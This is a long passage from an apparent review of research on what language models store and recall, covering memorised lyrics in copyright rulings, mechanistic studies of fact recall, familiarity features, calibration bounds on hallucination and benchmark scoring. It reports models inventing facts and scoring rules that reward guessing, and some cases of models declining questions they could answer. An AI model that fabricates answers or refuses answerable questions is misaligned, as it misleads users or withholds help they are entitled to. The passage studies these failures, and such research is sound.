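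Getty had not claimed otherwise. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it argued that the law does not require an infringing copy to contain a copy. The High Court rejected this reading but gave permission to appeal on it, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* confirms that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

The rulings conflict less on the facts than their wording suggests. The Munich court examined particular lyrics and the outputs that reproduced them, while the London court did not have to resolve a dispute about particular photographs. One model can hold nine lyrics while another holds none of a given agency's pictures. The results for *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* show why it is unsafe to generalize in either direction, even about a single model.

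OpenAI also argued that nearly all of the outputs in the Munich case were hallucinations, because they departed from the real lyrics. But by the bits test, a model's parameters may hold nearly all of a lyric even when its output contains an invented word. Suppose a model gives 99 tokens of a lyric a probability of 0.99 each and one token a probability of only 0.01. It will almost always get that one token wrong, yet specifying the correct lyric takes only about 8 bits.

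## How a fact is recalled and how a model recognises a subject it knows

To recall where Obama was born, a model has to produce "Honolulu" from his name and the request for a birthplace, however the prompt is worded. Researchers have traced this computation through the model's layers, mostly in cases where the answer was right. They have also found that models encode whether a subject is familiar, and that this signal affects whether a model answers or declines.

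### Three steps from subject to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Each prompt gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (being owned by), and the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). They used only prompts that the two models they tested, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, completed correctly.

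In the first step, the model builds up the subject's hidden state. Only the last token of a name can draw on the whole name through attention, so Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to that token's hidden state at each layer and listed the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

They then measured how many of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with about 4% for the average of the name's starting vectors. The MLPs added most of this material. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

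This measure counts words related to the subject, whether or not they are true of it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the list included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". An enriched hidden state can therefore also contain material for a wrong answer, as in Cheang and colleagues' account of how a model comes to answer "Chicago" for Obama.

In the second step, the relation reaches the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Geva and colleagues found the layers where this happens by blocking attention from the last position to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but in later layers, so the last position receives the subject after the relation.

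In the third step, the model extracts the attribute. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. By the upper layers, the query at the last position reflects the relation, and some heads use it to pull the matching attribute out of the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues detected this by converting what attention added at the last position into tokens. For 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2 XL, the top token in at least one layer was the model's final answer.

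The attention heads do more than copy the subject's most prominent association. When they extracted the answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state. Some heads also seem to store associations themselves, since in 30% of extractions in GPT-2 XL, a single head's parameters linked a token of the subject's name to the answer.

The method did not detect extraction by attention in the remaining 32% of prompts. Some prompts may not involve recall at all. The GPT-2 XL set is probably the one in which Saynova and colleagues later attributed many correct answers to shortcuts, so the averages may mix recall with lucky guesses.

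### Where the fact is stored

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had introduced causal tracing, which searches for the hidden states that matter most to an answer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model usually no longer answers "Seattle". The third run has the same noise, but they restore one hidden state from the first run. The effect of that state is:

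indirect effect = P(Seattle with one state restored) − P(Seattle with noise only)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only a layer's MLP contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject.

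*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested this by changing what a model recalls about a subject. It treated one matrix W in an MLP as a lookup table, in which a vector k representing the subject retrieves a vector v representing what the model recalls about it. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, the method found a vector v* that would make the model answer "Paris". It then changed W so that Wk = v*, while altering what other vectors retrieve as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

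A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but it doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact. If causal tracing located facts, edits should work best at the layers where it finds the largest effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found almost no such relationship. Once the researchers accounted for which layer they edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

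The location also differs between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs had the largest effects on the subject's last token, as in the earlier work. In Qwen models, early attention mattered more. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern as Qwen, but it is based on Qwen, so it adds little independent support.

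Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers the subject's hidden state has to pass through. In prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the hidden state for the subject, "Angela Merkel", at one layer and reused it in every layer above. Across 2,000 facts per model, Llama 3.1 8B needed to process the subject only up to about layer 5 of 32 on average, and Qwen3 8B up to about layer 8 of 36.

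They then tried to skip some of these early layers as well, by replacing Merkel's hidden states there with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the answer did not depend on Merkel's states in those layers. The shortest routes found this way skipped at least one layer for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen, but they usually still contained several layers.

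The search also found a second route through deeper layers for about four-fifths of facts in both models. Hochman and colleagues caution that the models may never use these routes when nobody intervenes.

On this evidence, several layers have to process the subject in turn, and no single layer holds a fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at any step the computation has to pass through, which would explain why editing works in places where tracing finds little. These results leave the three-step account broadly intact because it doesn't depend on one storage site.

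### Features for known and unknown subjects

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their account doesn't cover questions about subjects the model has never encountered. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they left out all other subjects. These labels are imperfect because a model can correctly guess an attribute of a subject it doesn't know.

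They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones:

separation score = share of known subjects with the feature active − share of unknown subjects with it active

A perfect feature for known subjects would score 1, and reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown subjects. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of subject. The smaller model's top feature for unknown subjects responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", all slight alterations of real names. Features for unknown subjects were also more active on the titles of real songs released after the models were trained, so they don't respond only to odd-looking names.

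Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model to test whether these features affect its behaviour. Adding the feature for unknown subjects made the model decline almost every question, even where LeBron James was born. Adding the feature for known subjects reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. The model normally declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, but with this feature added it answered August 1, 1994.

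The researchers also altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write to the direction for unknown subjects, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the model normally uses the direction, because the steering vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states they were added to. Effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 recalls facts in much the same steps as GPT-2 XL, with heads in the upper layers moving attributes from the subject to the last position. These heads attended more to known subjects than to unknown ones. Adding the feature for unknown subjects reduced their attention even to a known subject, and adding the feature for known subjects increased it.

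If the heads take little from an unknown subject, any answer must depend more on the relation. The guess of "Portland" for Brenda Johnston is consistent with this.

### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". The name is unfamiliar to the model, but a sentence like this usually ends with a sport. When they asked the model, in its role as an assistant, which sport he plays, its reply was an apology that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

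They traced the start of the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. This group appears to be on by default, because features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and the assistant activate it. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further. The model can therefore decline without detecting anything special about Batkin.

A familiar name turns off the "can't answer" features, which are active by default. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features related to him activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

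Interventions partly confirmed this. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Other tests did not go as expected. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. In general, the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they found capture only part of the mechanism.

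### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

The same mechanism may explain how a familiar name can lead to a fabrication. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked it to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it said it could not confidently name one.

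None of the "known answer" features the researchers had identified were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy, and when they activated them for Batson, the model made up a paper. Despite their label, the features seem to have responded to Karpathy's name whether or not the model knew any of his papers. Once the features had weakened the default refusal, the model gave a plausible title from his field.

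This explanation is based on a single case of fabrication, but a larger test also found a wide gap between recognising names and knowing facts. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, by asking who various people were. The names included 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A probe on the hidden states before the answer distinguished famous from invented names almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size.

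The table shows how many of the 42 famous athletes each model described correctly. Under strict marking, all five sampled answers had to be fully correct. Under lenient marking, harmless omissions didn't count against an answer, but invented achievements still did.

| Model size (parameters) | Strict marking | Lenient marking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
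| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict figures are somewhat too low because the judge also failed some answers that the length limit had cut off. Even so, the smallest model separated the names about as well as the largest but produced very little accurate information about the people. It often identified an athlete correctly and then added a title he had never won.

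It was much harder to predict from the hidden states which answers about famous athletes would be right. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in one case, but results were inconsistent across models and marking thresholds. Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in a small Gemma chat model, where the best single feature for predicting errors reached 0.73. A familiarity signal is therefore a poor test of whether the model can recall a particular fact.

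### What else affects whether a model declines

A model may also decline a question it can answer. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku was told "You are a preschool student" and then asked about the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and that this sounded like a maths problem for grown-ups. Without the instruction, or in the role of a graduate student, it correctly simplified the root to 3√3.

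Features for young children and for playing a child's role boosted an "I don't know" feature. A feature for difficult problems also contributed. It was inactive when the model, playing a preschooler, was asked for the square root of 25, and the model answered. Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result from one example, but it shows that "I don't know" can come from the role a model is playing.

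The relation in the question also matters. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models about made-up subjects, using 15 relations and 200 questions per relation. The right response was always to decline, but models placed the non-existent Tedoso Hall in the United States and the non-existent star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

Lu and colleagues suspected that models fabricate more readily when one simple rule connects most subjects to their attributes. For each relation, they took the vectors s and o for real subjects and their attributes, and fitted a linear map ô = Ws + b that predicts o from s. They then scored the map on pairs it had not been fitted to:

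linearity = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a high score means the map brings the subject's vector much closer to the attribute's. In one example, the relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, and the relation between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62.

The more linear a relation was, the more often models fabricated an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. One possible reason is that the linear map that works for known landmarks can also turn the vector for an unknown one into something resembling a country. But relations also differ in how easy their answers are to guess, and the researchers could not fully separate the two explanations. They also did not intervene on the map to test whether it causes the fabrications.

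A model may also fail to use a signal that a probe can easily detect. In an informal forum study of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as predictions about the future, with 97.4% accuracy (averaged over the two classes). Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. On average, the probe placed the unanswerable questions that the model answered slightly further towards the unanswerable side than those it declined. However, the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, so the probe may have detected differences in style, and the result does not show that the model failed to use a signal of unanswerability.

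In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found the same gap when comparing models from four families on Polish names. In the largest model of each family, a probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. Some of this separation may reflect spelling, since a classifier using only the names' letters reached 0.79.

Only one of the four models, Gemma-4-12B, ever declined to answer. Steering it along a familiarity direction towards "unfamiliar" raised its refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" lowered its refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and it then wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about. Brzezinka derived the direction from the same athletes used in the test, so the effects may be smaller for other names.

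Without steering, Gemma-4-12B declined to answer 52% to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a general caution about biographies, in addition to any signal of familiarity. The models from the other three families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, gave 1,600 answers each and never declined, even when the person or city did not exist.

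## Why a model invents an answer it never learned

A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston will still name a city when it completes a sentence about where she was born, because a place name belongs there. It could instead break off and write "I have no idea", but Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that this rarely happens in the text a model learns from. A model that predicts such text well will therefore rarely do it either.

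"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" uses the example sentence "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A language model in a phone keyboard works as intended when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". If the same model writes whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false, because it can't work out what a stranger ate from what other people ate.

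### From good prediction to false statements

Kalai and Vempala turned this observation into a theorem about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule determines. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A text model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, equally often in real text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration. If raising or lowering the probabilities of all the model's likelier outputs by some factor would reduce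 its prediction error, training can still make that change.

However much text a model is trained on, some of the facts in new text will be missing from its training data. A calibrated model has to give unseen facts a total probability about equal to the share of facts that are new. It can't distinguish those facts from other plausible claims, so it spreads the probability over all of them, and most are false.

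Kalai and Vempala use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much of the next batch would be new. They count singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Removing a random training example removes its fact from the data only if that fact was a singleton, so the share of examples that contain singletons indicates how often one more example would bring a new fact.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 200 concern people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 800 cover 100 celebrities, eight times each. The singleton rate is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%, so about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people who are not in the data. For each of these people, the model can only pick one of 365 dates, and its expected error rate over all birthday statements is:

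0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

The errors are about people who are absent from the data, and the model may remember all 200 birthdays that appear there once. The 20% is a share of statements, whereas two-thirds of the people in this example's data are singletons.

The 2025 version of the theorem allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

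Here s is the singleton rate, w is the number of wrong answers available for each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ is the model's miscalibration. With s = 0.20 and δ = 0, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. For the 1,000 statements above, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

### Judging answers and generating them

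Kalai and colleagues derive this bound from a more general link between writing answers and judging them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. The model labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). Then:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements mislabelled) − (valid answers ÷ errors) − δ

When the model doesn't know a person's birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the model's error rate on the test is 0.5. The bound on its chance of picking a wrong date is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual chance is 364/365, also 99.7%.

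The general version covers errors not caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process tokens rather than letters, which makes correct and incorrect counts hard to tell apart. A related model counted correctly after first spelling the word out.

### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each fact can be stated in only one way, and that users ask about subjects as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail.

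They also assume that the answers are random and unrelated to one another. When this isn't true, the error rate can be lower. A model that has never encountered Astrid Lindgren can still guess "Sweden" from her name, so models should make fewer errors on birthplaces than the singleton rate suggests.

A low singleton rate does not guarantee few errors, because the theorem gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and Vempala reasoned that most publications appear many times in training text, in CVs, web pages and indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet invented references are among the best-known fabrications. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than databases do. The singleton argument therefore doesn't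 explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem on data they controlled. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. These models choose each entry based only on the previous one, so they can join parts of two true records into a false one. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem, because miscalibration also rose and the bound subtracts it.

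In one experiment, models were deliberately miscalibrated by repeating some of their training examples. Repeating as few as 5% of the examples reduced fabrication by up to 40%, without changing the singleton rate or lowering accuracy. The repetition shifts probability towards statements that appeared in training and away from new ones.

### Ways around the bound

Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Despite their paper's title, they do not claim that fabrication is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else never fabricates. The bound doesn't constrain this program because it predicts ordinary text poorly and so isn't calibrated. Developers can also train an assistant to decline to answer, as the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows.

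Later training disturbs calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala see this as a trade-off for fewer fabrications. But miscalibration only lowers the minimum error rate. The actual rate may not fall, because a model can become miscalibrated by guessing too confidently as well as by declining to answer. In a talk that shares its title with the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala blames training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

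Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that never innovates can't fabricate, but they prove that one that does innovate will fabricate with high probability, even if it gives up calibration and however large its training data.

The proof relies on a strong assumption from the original framework, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly answer sums it has never seen.

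Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace that assumption. They suppose that some unseen statements form a frontier, where each has a moderate chance of being true. If the frontier statements a model generates are true with an average probability of γ, then:

discoveries ÷ fabrications = γ ÷ (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.5, the model makes one discovery for each fabrication, and at γ = 0.1 it makes one for every nine.

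Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models to propose chemical formulas and edits to DNA sequences, while varying the share of singletons in the training data. More singletons led to more correct proposals that were not in the training data. False proposals for new materials also increased in the one model where they measured them. When they repeated the training data three or five times, calibration worsened and extra singletons no longer led to more correct new proposals.

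In the materials task, a singleton was a combination of elements that appeared once, which is a looser unit than a single fact. The scoring also accepted only exact matches with recorded materials, so some proposals counted as failures may have been valid. Even so, the results suggest that stopping a model from guessing at all would also prevent some correct new ideas.

### Why tests reward guessing

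Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from teaching a model to say "I don't know". Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than declining to answer. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses gains about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements.

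A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and the model is right with probability c. The expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t. Declining always scores 0, so answering is better only in that case. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of c.

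| Threshold t | Penalty | c = 10% | c = 60% | c = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that declining to answer might still score lower than a fair answer containing fabrications.

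In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how this affects a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. They applied it to four leading models from late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. The error rates below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a penalty.

| Model | Correct, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
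|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by between a third and more than two-thirds, but every model's accuracy also fell, so a developer who ranks versions by accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. With the rule stated, the models declined to answer more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

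This experiment shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much fabrication they cause. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause fabrications. The experiment only changed the instructions and scoring for models that were already trained. A direct test would be to train the same model once under each scoring rule and compare the results.

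### Structure in scrambled text

The statistical and incentive arguments don't depend on what happens in a model's hidden states. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) examined these states when the input contained little usable information. They shuffled the words of ordinary texts, ran the shuffled texts through the small language model Pythia-160m, and used sparse autoencoders to count the active features.

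The model activated more concepts on scrambled text than on normal text. When the researchers shuffled single words, an average of 81 extra features became active in layer 9. Shuffling longer runs of words, which leaves more of the meaning intact, had a smaller effect. They interpret this as the model imposing familiar structure on input that lacks it. However, they trained the autoencoders on normal text, so the autoencoders may just need more features to rebuild unfamiliar hidden states.

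In a separate experiment, Gemma 2B-IT summarised 1,006 ordinary articles, and another model scored each summary for claims that the article did not support. The features active while Gemma processed an article predicted 27% of the variation in these scores. They also predicted with 73% accuracy whether a summary would score above or below the median, compared with 50% for guessing.

Suresh and colleagues then switched off the ten features most closely linked to unsupported claims. On a scale where 1 is the worst, the average score of the worst-scoring quarter of summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of this drop may be regression to the mean, since summaries chosen for their extreme scores tend to score better on a second attempt anyway.

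The two experiments used different models, and the articles in the second were not scrambled, so the experiments don't show that the extra features found in scrambled text cause fabrications. The failures in the summaries also differ from inventing a birthday the model never learned, because the correct information was in the prompt.

### How often current models invent answers

The independent tester Artificial Analysis measures how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score in the current version of its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% wrongly and declines or partially answers the remaining 9%.

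In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of questions right and had a net score of 43, so it got about 24% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top net score at the time, at 44. Comparisons between editions are rough because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so it probably doesn't explain Claude's improvement.

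Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon. Whatever their accuracy, each of these two models answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer whenever it might be wrong, so a low rate doesn't show that a model has wide knowledge.

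These figures don't separate facts a model never learned from facts it learned but fails to produce. The ranking also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering is worthwhile at any confidence above 50%. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, although the model might decline more often if the question included that penalty.

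## Wrong answers when the right one is available inside the model

The singleton argument concerns facts missing from the training data. If many errors instead concern facts the model learned, developers could reduce fabrication by making those facts easier to recall, without adding training data.

### Encoded, decodable, probable and produced

Researchers who say that a model "knew" the right answer but gave a wrong one may mean several different things.

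| The right answer is | What this means | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | The parameters hold the fact | They look for a prompt that draws out the answer without containing it |
| Decodable | A named reading method can recover the answer from the hidden states | They train a probe or apply the logit lens |
| Probable | The model gives the answer a high probability | They add up the probabilities of its different wordings |
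| Produced | The answer appears in the output | They read the output |

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that the right answer could sometimes be decoded from a model's hidden states when the model chose another option. One probe learned to identify the right option from these states, and another learned to predict the model's choice. The first was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted those answers with over 90% accuracy.

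However, such signals are not always specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that another model's hidden states are usually about as good as a model's own for predicting whether that model will answer correctly. The model's own states predicted better only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and only by about 5%.

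### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define hidden knowledge by comparing two ways of ranking answers. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its hidden states ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any method that uses only its output probabilities. For each question, they calculate:

knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

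The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden states as it processed the question with a candidate answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

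| Answer | Probability of generating it | Score when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

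Only the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones. But its top score is below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 would mark every answer on the list as wrong.

The main study covered about 1,700 questions for each of three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, all of which are hard to guess. For every model and type of question, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than the best external score. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%, for example. It was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

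Asking the model to check an answer always gave the best external score. The model would therefore accept some right answers from a user that it rarely generates itself.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of the questions, or 7.2% under stricter conditions. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples probably has less than about a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one sample, so a user would be unlikely to find it by sampling a few more times.

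Greedy decoding had an accuracy of 21.2%. Choosing the probe's top answer from the 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%. When the researchers also added the right answers missing from the samples, accuracy reached 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the right answers.

Gekhman and colleagues kept the subjects and answers in the training questions separate from those in the test questions, to prevent the probe from learning the facts during its own training. In a balanced test, classifiers that used only the words of the question and answer scored about 50%, the same as guessing, while the probe scored 64%. The hidden states therefore contain a signal, but a weak one for judging single answers.

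Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. They asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from given premises, and it answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" already gave an AUROC of 0.89. The model always answered "yes" because that score was always higher. Requiring a larger lead over "no" before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

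A misplaced cut-off can't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues measured only the order of the answers' scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. A more serious challenge is a second finding by Villuri and colleagues that, when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes did. The word-based controls in *Inside-Out* are evidence against the visible text explaining its gap, but they may not capture everything that the ten features do.

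### Empty shelves and lost keys

Outside researchers can't probe the leading commercial models because the developers keep the parameters private. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies only on the models' answers. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact it can't recall.

One study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and two tasks to test whether a model had encoded each fact. In the first task, the model continued the article's text from just before the answer. In the second, it saw the same text with the last sentence replaced by a question. The fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

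To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two that followed the direction of the article and two that reversed it. For example, one question was where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse was which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on each of the four.

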